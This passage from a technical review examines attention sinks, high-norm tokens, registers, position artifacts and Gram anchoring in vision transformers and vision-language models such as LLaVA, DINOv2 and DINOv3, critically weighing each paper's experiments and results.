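and count a token as a sink if φ is at least 20. With D = 4,096, this means that one coordinate holds at least a tenth of the token's squared length.

Luo and colleagues found that tokens with high norms in the encoder have large values at different coordinates in the language model (982, 2494 and 3263). They therefore treat the two groups as separate kinds of sink. An encoder edit should remove the first kind, but there is no obvious reason it would remove the second.

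A reader also cannot recognize the language model's sinks just by checking whether they lie in the background. In the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of the sinks lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all visual tokens. Almost one in ten sinks lay on a labelled object, where the attention peak would look like a correct location.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sinks, which hardly changed performance. They also measured how much each visual token added to the text tokens, which depends on the visual token's value vector as well as its attention weight. The sinks added much less than other visual tokens, so they have less influence than their brightness on an attention map suggests.

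The attention that sinks receive still seems necessary in some heads. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' attention to other visual tokens. When they did this only in heads that already attended mostly to non-sink patches, the score on MM-Vet, a test of general image understanding, rose from 31.1 to 33.7. When they did it in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.

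### Deleting tokens to find where object information is

Deleting tokens can show which ones the answer depends on, whereas attention weights don't. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, deleted selected visual tokens by replacing them with an average visual token computed from 50,000 images. They used photographs with one target object that took up about 2–4% of the image. They kept only those in which the model named the object correctly but failed to name it after they had covered it with noise.

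The table gives the percentage of LLaVA 1.5's correct answers that became wrong. "High-norm" means having a norm more than two standard deviations above the mean.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describe the image | Is the object there? | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent patches (33.4) | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
| High-norm (3.1) | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
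| Highest gradient (5) | 2.6 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Random (5) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is concentrated at the object's location. In support of this, replacing 40 random tokens, more than were replaced in the second row, changed at most 2.4% of answers.

The result for the high-norm tokens is weaker evidence. There are only a quarter as many of them as object tokens, and the five tokens with the highest gradients, which should matter most to the answer, had just as small an effect. In the first two tests, all the percentages for LLaVA 1.5 are also multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. That suggests a sample of about 40 images, far fewer than the 4,318 that passed the filters, and 5.1% would be two images. Finally, one would not expect a summary of the whole image to contain much information about an object that covers 2–4% of it.

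Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig ran a better-matched version with 2,248 objects in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They asked the models for the coordinates of a box around the object. The score is the share of boxes whose Jaccard similarity with the true box exceeded a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For the last three rows, they replaced about 1% of the visual tokens in LLaVA and 4% in InternVL3.5, a newer model with a different encoder.

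| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| High-norm | 35.1 | 46.5 | 72.6 |
| Highest gradient | 31.5 | 38.8 | 43.6 |
| Random | 35.5 | 46.7 | 72.3 |

When the number of tokens is equal, high-norm tokens matter no more than random ones, while the highest-gradient tokens clearly matter more. Replacing the high-norm tokens also changed the models' object-naming scores by at most 1.4 points. So these models don't seem to need the high-norm tokens for either task.

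Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied randomly chosen tokens from inside an object into the ring of patches around it, and the predicted boxes grew to match. This is good evidence that the models infer an object's extent from the positions of the tokens that encode it.

When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens, the box score of LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 35.3 to 1.9, but its score for naming objects rose from 58.1 to 62.4. A correct answer that there is a dog is therefore weak evidence that LLaVA used the dog's position.

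### Whole-image content and whether the model uses it

The deletion tests support treating the high-norm tokens as noise. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also describes visual sinks as absorbing attention that would otherwise go to objects. Luo and colleagues, however, regard the high-norm tokens from the encoder as useful summaries.

They trained linear classifiers on the average of each image's high-norm tokens and, for comparison, on the average of five randomly chosen ordinary tokens. These are the accuracies for CLIP, in per cent:

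| What the classifier predicts | Chance | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object class | 10.0 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Brightness of the scene | 25.0 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Number of objects | 25.0 | 44.7 | 55.5 |
| Quadrant containing the object | 25.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 |

The high-norm tokens indicate what the object is, but hardly where it is. (The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary tokens in the last row, because averaging five of them discards the information about which patches they came from.)

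The language model can also decode this content. Luo and colleagues ran the visual tokens through it without letting them exchange information, then converted the results into words. In 300 photographs of cats, the high-norm tokens were strongly associated with "cat", and ordinary tokens much less so.

One experiment tested whether the content of the high-norm tokens helps the model answer questions. For 600 questions, the model received either only the high-norm tokens or only the others. With the high-norm tokens alone, it did well on questions about simple images and overall content, while leaving them out improved its answers about local detail. This is the most direct evidence that the language model can use these tokens as a summary of the image.

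In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed the high-norm tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. Removing the language model's own sinks left it at 52.7. They also found that the average high-norm token of one image had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to that of another, and concluded that these tokens are redundant placeholders with no meaningful content about the particular image.

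The similarity doesn't establish that, any more than it did for the nearly parallel outliers in DINOv2. Luo and colleagues' classifier evidently uses information in the small differences between the tokens.

The removal result is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with the summary view. If the ordinary tokens together contain the same information, the high-norm tokens can be enough to answer some questions without being needed for any. The classifier can identify the object class from five ordinary tokens about half the time, and the language model has more than 500 of them. The high-norm tokens therefore seem to be redundant rather than empty.

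The two papers also disagree about attention. Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely disregards the encoder's high-norm tokens, whereas Luo and colleagues measured about seven times the usual attention to them. They may have studied different tokens. Fan and colleagues select tokens with a norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer, but LLaVA takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. Luo and colleagues observe that the outliers are weaker in the last layer.

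Swapping the high-norm tokens between two photographs would test the summary view more directly. If the language model sometimes answers "cat" when given the ordinary tokens from a dog photograph and the high-norm tokens from a cat photograph, it must be using the summary even when it doesn't need it.

### Reading a position from attention

A peak on a high-norm token does not show where the dog is, whether these tokens are noise or a summary. If they are noise, removing the peak makes the map more accurate. If they are a summary, the model may have used information about the dog that is stored at a patch of wall, and removing the peak could hide something the answer depended on.

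Sinks also stay in place when the question changes. In an example from *SAGE* (2026), attention in the middle layers moved to a menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso and to a wall clock when it was about the time, but the sinks did not move. Comparing maps for two questions about the same image should therefore reveal many of the false peaks.

It is less clear which layers to use. Kang and colleagues saw visual sinks from layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B onwards, but *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that they emerged only at layer 31 in a model for video and sound. Averaging over all layers mixes maps that have sinks with maps that don't.

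Even an attention map without sinks can miss much of what the answer depends on. Neo and colleagues blocked all attention from the last token before the answer to the object's patches and their neighbours, in every layer. On the open questions, LLaVA 1.5 kept 67% of its original performance. When they replaced the same patches with average tokens, only 13% of the correct answers remained correct. Much of the information about the object must therefore reach the answer through other tokens, perhaps the words of the question, and the last token's attention map doesn't show that route.

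### Reading a position from a decoded word

The other way to locate a concept is to decode each visual token into a word. The logit lens does this by multiplying a token from some layer of the language model by the matrix that normally turns the model's final vectors into word scores. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how to turn these scores into a map by choosing a word such as "cat" and colouring each patch by its score for that word. The map resembles a text-to-patch map from CLIP, except that the language model has already processed the tokens.

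Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to its class name. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a model from another family, the figure was 6.5%. Some of the remaining patches decoded to more specific words, such as parts of "diamond" for the pattern on a sweater, so these percentages understate how often the decoded word fits.

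A missing word is therefore poor evidence that the object is absent. Another reason for caution is that, in *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), many patches decoded to commas and articles in late layers, but to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" once a component shared with text was removed.

False positives are the greater problem for locating objects. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, "cat" was the typical word for high-norm tokens, which mostly lie in the background. If these tokens summarise the image, the word correctly describes the photograph but not the patch. The decoded word also depends on the method. Fan and colleagues compared the same kind of token with the language model's input vectors for words, before any of the model's layers had processed the token, and the closest match was the fragment "igh".

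The language model itself can also write such content into a patch's token. Neo and colleagues found numbers, possibly counts of the objects, at background patches in a photograph of apples. When they replaced those patches' input tokens with average ones, the numbers still appeared there in later layers. The replacement left nothing about those patches in the input, so the numbers can't have come from them.

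## Patch similarity in DINOv3, a model trained with registers

The CLIP encoder in LLaVA has no registers, so high-norm tokens can explain at least some of its stray peaks. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a better test of whether registers are enough to keep similarity maps reliable. Its largest version has four registers and no high-norm patch tokens, but its similarity maps still got worse during training.

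*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about six times as many as the giant DINOv2. It has 40 layers and 4,096 entries per token. The training objectives are largely those of DINOv2, and the main phase lasts a million steps. Training images are 256 pixels wide and patches are 16 pixels wide, so the grid again has 16 × 16 cells.

### Similarity maps that get worse with training

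Siméoni and colleagues chose a reference patch and mapped its cosine similarity to all other patches at several points in training. After 200,000 steps, the maps were smooth and the high values were in the right places. From 600,000 steps on, a growing number of irrelevant patches were also highly similar to the reference.

Scores on patch-level tasks fell too. Segmentation scores on VOC photographs, measured with a linear layer, peaked at around 200,000 steps and then declined, both for this 7-billion-parameter model and for a giant-sized one. The 7-billion-parameter model ended below its early level. ImageNet accuracy, measured on the class token, kept rising throughout, so monitoring classification alone would not have revealed the decline.

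Comparing two separate experiments gives a rough estimate of the decline. On ADE20k, a model with registers scored 53.0 after 150,000 steps, while the fully trained model scored 50.3 before the repair described below. ImageNet accuracy was 86.6% for the first model and 88.2% for the second.

The cosine similarity between the class token and the patch tokens also rose during training. Siméoni and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch tokens were becoming less local. That seems reasonable, but a uniform rise would brighten the whole map instead of producing spots. For individual patches to stand out, some must have taken on more of the shared content than others.

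For example, suppose every token is the sum of a whole-image part, which points the same way in all patches, and a local part of length 1. The local parts are at right angles to the whole-image part and to each other, so no two patches have any local content in common. The whole-image part has length 1 in the reference, 0.5 in patch A and 2 in patch B. Then

cos(reference, A) = (1 × 0.5) / (√2 × √1.25) = 0.32

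cos(reference, B) = (1 × 2) / (√2 × √5) = 0.63

B looks twice as similar to the reference as A, although neither resembles it locally. Rescaling all three tokens to the same length doesn't change either similarity, so this can happen even in a model whose patch tokens all have the same norm. It is a guess that this happened in DINOv3. Removing the class token's direction from every patch token and redrawing the maps would be a simple test.

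### Stable norms and outlier dimensions

Siméoni and colleagues distinguish this decline from the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues described, because with registers the patch norms stayed stable throughout training. They also checked that the registers worked. A 7-billion-parameter model without them had high-norm patches in the sky and other plain areas after 150,000 steps, and using four registers removed these patches.

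The scores barely changed. ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, and the ADE20k score fell from 53.2 to 53.0. Adding a learned key and value to the attention step, much like the constant pair that restored OpenCLIP's accuracy, left some high-norm patches in place and gave an ADE20k score of 52.7.

This comparison ended before the decline starts at around 200,000 steps, so it can't show whether registers slow or reduce the decline. The longer training run shows that they don't prevent it.

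Stable norms show that no patch token became unusually long, but a token of normal length could still have started to hold whole-image information, as in the example above. Attention maps from the same training steps as the similarity maps would show whether the irrelevant patches also draw unusual attention, as a token of normal length did in the Large DINOv2.

DINOv3 does have another kind of outlier, in which a few of the 4,096 coordinates reach very large values in all patches of all images. These values grow with depth, are largest at the output, and increase during training. The massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2, by contrast, appeared in only a few tokens per image. A norm map can't reveal coordinates that are large everywhere, because they raise every patch's norm by about the same amount.

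These large entries can still distort a cosine map. The invented tokens A and B had a cosine similarity of 0.92 because they shared one large entry, and in DINOv3 every pair of patches shares such entries. All the values in a map could therefore fall between about 0.9 and 1, even if the patches are ranked correctly. This matters for methods with a fixed threshold, such as TokenCut, which links patches whose cosine similarity exceeds a chosen value. Siméoni and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.4, and with any of these TokenCut would link every pair of patches in such a map.

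The final layer normalization has learned to scale these coordinates down, so Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it before using the last layer's tokens. For earlier layers, they found that its learned values can hurt performance on some tasks, and that rescaling each coordinate based on the data worked better.

Removing the large coordinates from the finished model hardly affected performance, but penalizing them during training did harm. These coordinates apparently help the model learn but carry little information about the image.

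### Gram anchoring

To repair the maps, Siméoni and colleagues added a training objective that works directly on the Gram matrix. They call it Gram anchoring. The model in training is the student, and an earlier checkpoint of the same training run, the Gram teacher, supplies the target:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is one of the student's patch tokens for an image, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the Gram teacher's tokens for the same image. The products are therefore tables of cosine similarities, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. If an unrelated pair of patches has a cosine of 0.1 in the teacher and 0.6 in the student, the pair adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss, because it appears twice in each table.

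Row j of such a table is the similarity map for reference patch j. If the loss reached zero, the student's maps for that image would be identical to the teacher's for every reference patch.

The tokens themselves could still be quite different. If R is any rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space, then

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = X R Rᵀ Xᵀ = X Xᵀ

so turning all the tokens of an image together costs nothing. Their lengths are free as well, since the loss divides them out. This leaves room for the improvements in classification from the long training. Asking the student to reproduce the teacher's tokens themselves would have pulled it back towards everything the early checkpoint had learned, including its weaker whole-image features.

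Siméoni and colleagues started anchoring only after the full million steps, to save computation. They gave the new loss twice the weight of the patch-level objective and replaced the Gram teacher with a more recent model every 10,000 steps, at most three times. Most of the improvement on patch-level tasks came within the first 10,000 steps of anchoring, even though the model's maps were already badly degraded when it began.

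In a second version, the Gram teacher received the image at twice the normal resolution, and its token grid was shrunk to the student's size before the similarities were computed. The table gives linear-layer results for both versions. A lower depth error is better.

| Gram teacher's training steps | Teacher's resolution | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k segmentation | NYU depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
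| No anchoring | | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 | Normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 | Double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 | Double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

At normal resolution, anchoring brings the segmentation score back to about the level the model had after 150,000 training steps. The more detailed teacher adds another 2.1 points, raising the score above that level. Classification scores fall by at most 0.3 points. A teacher from one million steps was harmful, which fits the explanation because its similarities had already degraded.

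Shrinking the teacher's grid also smooths the maps, which raises the same worry as training defective DINOv2 tokens to match their neighbours: the maps may become smoother without becoming more accurate. But here the scores against labelled regions rose by several points, so the maps can't have become merely smoother. They could still be worse for small objects without much effect on the average score.

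Most DINOv3 users will not run the largest model. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate it, without Gram anchoring because they saw no loss of consistency in the smaller models. Any effect of anchoring on these models therefore comes from the large one.

### What anchored similarities leave out

Because the loss compares patches only within one image, the tokens of two images could rotate differently without any penalty. The same network computes both sets of tokens, so large differences are unlikely, but the loss does nothing to keep a dog's ear in one photograph similar to a dog's ear in another.

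Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested what Gram anchoring preserves. They trained Base and Large models on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with DINO's image-level objective and DINOv2's patch-level objective, and added anchoring at epoch 260. The Gram teacher was a checkpoint from epoch 250, either of the same kind of model or of one trained with the image-level objective alone.

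They measured two things:

- For local appearance, a linear model predicts a patch's colours, edges and texture from its token.
- For correspondence, they cut a region covering a tenth of the image, enlarge it, and find the most similar patch in the full image for each patch of the enlarged crop. A match counts as correct if it lies inside the original region, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

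In the Base model, anchoring mainly improved correspondence. Accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the ordinary teacher and to 40.8% with the image-level teacher, while the appearance results changed little. The patch-level objective had lowered this model's accuracy by about 17 points, so the image-level teacher recovered nearly all of the loss.

The results differed for the Large model, where the ordinary teacher hardly changed how well appearance could be predicted. The image-level teacher improved all six appearance measures in the last layer, although they stayed below those of a model without the patch-level objective. However, the image-level teacher lowered patch-matching accuracy, and neither teacher consistently improved correspondence. The ordinary teacher made the Large model better at segmentation but worse at tracking objects through video, which depends on matching patches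 between frames.

Weng and colleagues suggest that anchoring preserves whatever the teacher's similarities contain. If the teacher no longer distinguishes two textures, the student can match its similarities perfectly and still fail to distinguish them. This remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why the choice of teacher mattered so much.

The experiment used far smaller models and a far smaller dataset than DINOv3. Its teacher came from five sixths of the way through training, whereas DINOv3's best teachers came from the first fifth. Since a late teacher was harmful in DINOv3, the results for the ordinary teacher may understate what an early one could do. DINOv3 is also good at matching across images. On SPair, a benchmark for finding the same part on different objects of a class, its largest model recovers 58.7% of correspondences, compared with 56.1% for DINOv2. It is unclear whether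 anchoring contributed to this result, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Patterns tied to position

Some false similarities depend on where a patch lies in the grid. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced such patterns to the position vectors that a vision transformer adds to its patches, and gave three pieces of evidence:

- When DINOv2 received an input of all zeros, its output showed patterns much like those in its output for a photograph.
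- A DINOv2 trained without position vectors didn't have the patterns.
- In a video, the patterns stayed at about the same place in the frame while the content changed.

With an input of zeros, only the position vectors distinguish one patch from another, so any pattern has to come from them. This makes the first result weaker than it looks, but the pattern's resemblance to those in real photographs is informative. The model trained without position vectors is better evidence of a cause.

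Yang and colleagues found patterns similar to these artifacts in DINOv2 models from Small to Large, including sizes where no token has an extreme norm, so the artifacts are not simply high-norm tokens.

To remove the patterns, they took 768 random crops of each image, so that the same object appeared at many grid positions. This let them separate what moves with the object from what stays at a fixed position. They then trained a single extra transformer layer to reproduce the cleaned tokens directly. The table shows results for the Base DINOv2 before and after adding this layer. LOST scores are again the percentage of correctly placed boxes.

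| DINOv2 Base | VOC 2012 segmentation | ADE20k segmentation | LOST, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 83.6 / 84.8 | 47.3 / 48.7 | 30.8 / 58.0 |
| With registers | 83.6 / 84.5 | 48.2 / 49.3 | 38.0 / 56.1 |

Yang and colleagues report that weak artifacts persist in the model with registers, and that the extra layer improves its ADE20k results about as much as those of the model without registers. The gain with LOST is far larger, but it isn't directly comparable with earlier LOST results, because Yang and colleagues used token norms to indicate where objects are. After cleaning, the norms were higher on objects, an effect they hadn't aimed for.

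Averaging many views of an image improves its tokens even if no position pattern exists. Yang and colleagues checked this with a segmentation test that uses the cleaned tokens without the extra layer. The original tokens scored 65.4. Combining the views raised the score to 67.8, and modelling a fixed pattern as well raised it to 70.8. Separating out the pattern therefore seems to account for a little over half of the gain.

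*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from 100 microscope images of materials, in which no direction or position should be special. A linear model using the tokens of a small DINOv2 with registers could explain at least 80% of the variation in patch position. Some of the tokens' coordinates were almost pure gradients from one side of the grid to the other, whatever the image showed.

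In the earlier tests of high-norm tokens, being able to predict a token's position from its contents was a sign that it still held local information. But positional information can be a nuisance in a similarity map. Two patches of plain wall may have similar tokens partly because both are near the left edge.

### Position in DINOv3

DINOv3 rotates queries and keys in the attention step so that their match depends on the distance between patches, instead of adding position vectors to its tokens. Even so, Pawlowsky and colleagues also found absolute position in DINOv3's tokens, and in more coordinates in deeper layers. This information probably comes from a patch's surroundings, since a patch at the edge has neighbours on one side only.

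*AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes a system for operating electron microscopes, averages DINOv3's cosine similarity maps over 45 micrographs. Average similarity is high near the edge when the reference patch is at the edge, and near the centre when the patch is there. This pattern is stronger in later layers. Neighbouring patches may also be similar because they show connected material, so maps within one image can't fully separate the effect of position from that of content.

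Comparing two unrelated images avoids this problem. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) took a reference from one photograph and computed its similarity map over another. DINOv3's maps often highlighted the right object, but they also showed high similarity at the reference's original position, mostly when the second photograph had plain background there. A plain background patch has little content of its own, so a shared position can dominate the score.

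They estimated the responsible directions by passing an image of pure noise through the model, then removed the leading 500 from every token. On SPair, the share of points matched correctly at the middle of three tolerances rose from 45.0% to 50.0% for DINOv3, but only from 50.5% to 50.8% for DINOv2. The higher scores suggest that removing so many directions discarded little that was useful for matching.

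Lin and colleagues used noise images to find regular patterns in DINOv2's keys, and they found such patterns in DINOv3's keys too. In the Base model, 2% of the directions accounted for 65% of the variance of the keys on real photographs. With these keys, TokenCut scored between 39.6 and 42.5 on VOC 2007 across the three model sizes they tested, far below the original DINO's score. Scaling these directions down raised the scores to between 63.2 and 68.1.

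Siméoni and colleagues, however, report that DINOv3 beats DINO and DINOv2 by 5.9 points when using TokenCut on VOC 2007. They used the largest model, output tokens instead of keys, and the best of several similarity thresholds. The use of output tokens may well be the main reason, since Lin and colleagues' correction helped the small DINOv2's keys far more than its output tokens. This would also help explain why Cuttano and colleagues, who looked at DINOv2's output, saw only weak position effects.

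It is not yet known why position is so prominent in DINOv3. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring amplifies it, because keeping similarities stable could also preserve similarities that come from position. They also mention DINOv3's different position encoding as a possible reason.

Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence for a third factor, the patch-level objective. In every self-supervised model they traced, the noise patterns were strong in the middle layers. They faded towards the output under the image-level objective but stayed strong under the patch-level one. Models trained from scratch with the same data and architecture showed the same difference, and removing the patch-level objective from a trained model made the patterns fade. A possible reason is that a model trained to predict hidden patches learns strong associations between position and content, which show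 up even when the image is blank.

Anchoring could still strengthen the patterns. One could test this by passing the same noise images through the largest DINOv3 just before and just after the anchoring phase.

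## Similarity to the class token and the Point-in-Box test

In DINOv3, patch tokens became more similar to the class token while the similarity maps got worse. A patch token's similarity to the class token, called the Patch Score, can also be used to look for the main subject of an image. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tested how often a map of Patch Scores peaks on the object and whether registers help.

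The Point-in-Box test uses ImageNet validation images with a single labelled object. Each patch has a Patch Score, which measures its similarity to the class token. The result is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score falls inside the object's bounding box. ResNets have no class token, so their patches are compared with a pooled summary of all patches, normally the average.

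| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Images with text (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens from the first two transformers, but the peak still lay outside the box in about 60% of images. The scores fell slightly, even though removing outliers had a good chance of helping on a test where a single stray token can decide the result for an image. The drop is too small to show that registers do harm, since the paper lists DINO's transformer at 45.3 in one table and 44.5 in another.

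DINO's low score is the most surprising, because DINO has no high-norm tokens and LOST works well with its keys. A model's patch vectors can therefore separate objects from background well even when its map of similarity to the class token is poor.

There is also some doubt about which similarity measure the test used. An earlier draft of Shi and Yang's *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* defines the Patch Score as a dot product, while the final paper defines it as a cosine. Both versions list the same results. A dot product favours high-norm tokens, so the difference could matter for the two models that have them.

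### What a random patch would score

The chance that a randomly picked patch lands in the box equals the share of the image that the box covers, so the scores need to be compared with the average box size.

Estimates of that size differ. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) gives 48.2% for the ImageNet training images that have boxes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that an object fills 35.8% of the image in the average category of the validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) finds an average of 33% over 96,051 boxes.

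The two lower figures count every object separately, so images with many small objects pull them down. Suppose one image has a single box covering 60% of it and another has four boxes covering 10% each. The average over the five boxes is 20%, but Point-in-Box would use only the first image. The right baseline is therefore probably closer to 48% than to 33%. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) also suggests that the objects are often large, because a box around the whole image counts as correct in about 40% of ImageNet images, which requires an object that fills at least half the image.

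All the transformers in the table score somewhat below chance if the baseline is 48%, and slightly above it if the baseline is 36%. Either way, their peaks have little to do with where the object is. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the map, but it is weaker evidence than a strong bias toward the background would be. Shi and colleagues have better evidence of such a bias from the full set of scores in a Base model trained with labels, where background patches dominate the highest scores and object patches cluster at lower ones.

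The comparison with ResNets doesn't depend on the baseline, but the position of objects in the images could affect it. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that the object is in the centre of most ImageNet images, so always choosing the central patch should beat choosing at random. Part of the ResNets' lead could come from a tendency to score central patches higher. Repeating the test on images with objects near the edge would show how much of the lead comes from this tendency.

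### Lazy aggregation

Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores to what they call lazy aggregation. Training evaluates only the whole image, and attention connects all patches, so the model can spread the object's content over the background patches, which are usually the majority. The class token can then collect that content from the background. On this account, high-norm tokens are a late symptom that appears only in larger models, while misplaced Patch Scores occur in models of every size from the start of training.

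Shi and colleagues followed a Base transformer during training on ImageNet. Its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 0.42 to 0.44 as its accuracy improved, and stayed well below a ResNet-50's. They conclude that object content spreads into the background from the beginning of training. But the score would also start near chance and stay there if the class token never came to resemble object patches. An untrained network would be a useful comparison.

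Their masking experiment gives a clearer result. They ranked each image's patches by Patch Score, masked some of them in the input, and ran the Base model again. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not reduce accuracy, and at some masking levels raised it by as much as 1.2 points. Masking the lowest-scoring patches first reduced accuracy by up to 60 points.

So the model doesn't need the pixels under its highest-scoring patches, which is consistent with those patches being background. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the class token collects object content from them. If that content reaches them through attention, it was never in the masked pixels, and other patches can carry it when the model processes the masked image. A more direct test would be to delete the high-scoring tokens in a late layer, after the content has moved. Lazy aggregation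 predicts that this would cause a large loss of accuracy.

Masking also produces images unlike those the model saw in training. If the masked patches are mostly background, the remaining patches roughly show the object's outline, which might make classification easier and could explain the small gain.

### Larger patches and shorter attention

To test the two proposed causes separately, Shi and colleagues first trained a Base model with patches 28 pixels wide instead of 16. They estimate that this lowers the proportion of background tokens by about 10%. The Point-in-Box score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Shi and Yang call the improvement unstable in their draft.

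Some of this gain could come from the way the test counts patches. Its definition leaves open whether a patch that straddles the edge of the box is inside. If any overlap counts, larger patches raise the chance level. Take a 224-pixel image and a box 156 pixels wide and high, which covers 48% of the image. If the box lies away from the image border, a patch of width P overlaps it with an average probability of

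((156 + P) / 224)²

The chance level is 59% for patches of 16 pixels and 67% for patches of 28. This increase of 8 points is as large as the reported gain, so it could account for the gain. If only the patch's centre counts, the chance level stays at about 48% and this explanation fails.

The second experiment restricted attention in a small transformer to windows of 4 × 4 patches.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Point-in-Box |
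|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

This supports the explanation better because the patch size stays the same. The lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the higher score, since the Base model's score hardly changed as its accuracy rose during training. Long-range attention therefore seems to contribute to the misplaced peaks.

It may not be the only cause. With windows in every layer, the peak still fell outside the box in about 40% of images. If the windows are fixed and no other token carries information between them, a distant background patch cannot have received the object's content. A peak there would need a different explanation, perhaps that the pooled vector contains a lot of background, such as the water around a boat.

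The small model's starting score of 50.1 is also more than 7 points above the Base model's. Differences in size and training seem to change the score about as much as using larger patches did.

### Building the class vector from selected patches

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model summarizes the image. It replaces the usual class token with a vector built from selected patch tokens after the last layer. The selection happens separately for each of the D entries:

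1. Treat the entries of each patch token xᵢ as a signal, and use a Fourier transform to smooth out rapid changes from one entry to the next. Call the result x̂ᵢ.
2. Give entry j of patch i a stability score, Sᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢⱼ / (|x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
3. For each j, average the original entries xᵢⱼ over the K patches with the highest scores.

For example, if an entry is 2.0 before smoothing and 1.9 after, its score is about 19. An entry that drops from 2.0 to 1.0 scores about 1.

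The justification is that tokens on an object should vary less from entry to entry than background tokens. This is doubtful in general, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Shuffling the entries of all tokens in the same way and rearranging the weights to match would not change what an ordinary vision transformer computes, but it would change how smooth its tokens are. However, a model trained with the selection rule can learn to make object tokens smooth.

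The comparison of pooling methods below is the most useful evidence. The models are Base transformers trained on images with text. The last two columns give segmentation scores from text-to-patch similarity.

| How the model forms the image vector | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| Largest value of each entry | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
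| LaSt-ViT, K = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |

Averaging all patches does little better than attention, although it gives every patch token a direct path to the training objective. Selecting half of them for each entry raises the VOC score by more than 60 points. Lazy aggregation may explain the difference. When every patch contributes to the average, writing the object's content into all of them can help the model, but it helps less when only some entries count. Taking the largest values achieves most of the VOC gain without a Fourier transform, so selection seems to matter more than smoothing, at least on VOC.

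LaSt-ViT also raised Point-in-Box from 42.7 to 55.1 for the label-trained transformer, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. The high-norm tokens disappeared as well. The Point-in-Box gains are harder to interpret than the segmentation scores because the reference vector is now built from entries of selected patches, so those patches resemble it partly by construction. Text-to-patch segmentation avoids this problem because its reference comes from the text encoder.

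For their main results on text-supervised models, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned existing weights because training from scratch would have been expensive. The VOC score rose from 49.0 to 75.0 for the Base CLIP and from 17.1 to 72.4 for the Large one. The average precision of a detector that used the frozen Base encoder also rose, from 17.5 to 33.3, on object classes that had no training boxes.

The gains on harder collections were much smaller. On COCO-Stuff, the Base CLIP's score rose from 7.2 to 11.8. The corrections to CLIP's last layers that Bai and colleagues compared all scored higher, without retraining. Their protocol differs, but unmodified CLIP did worse under it, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the gap. LaSt-ViT therefore doesn't replace these corrections for locating named concepts, and combining the two might work better than either alone.

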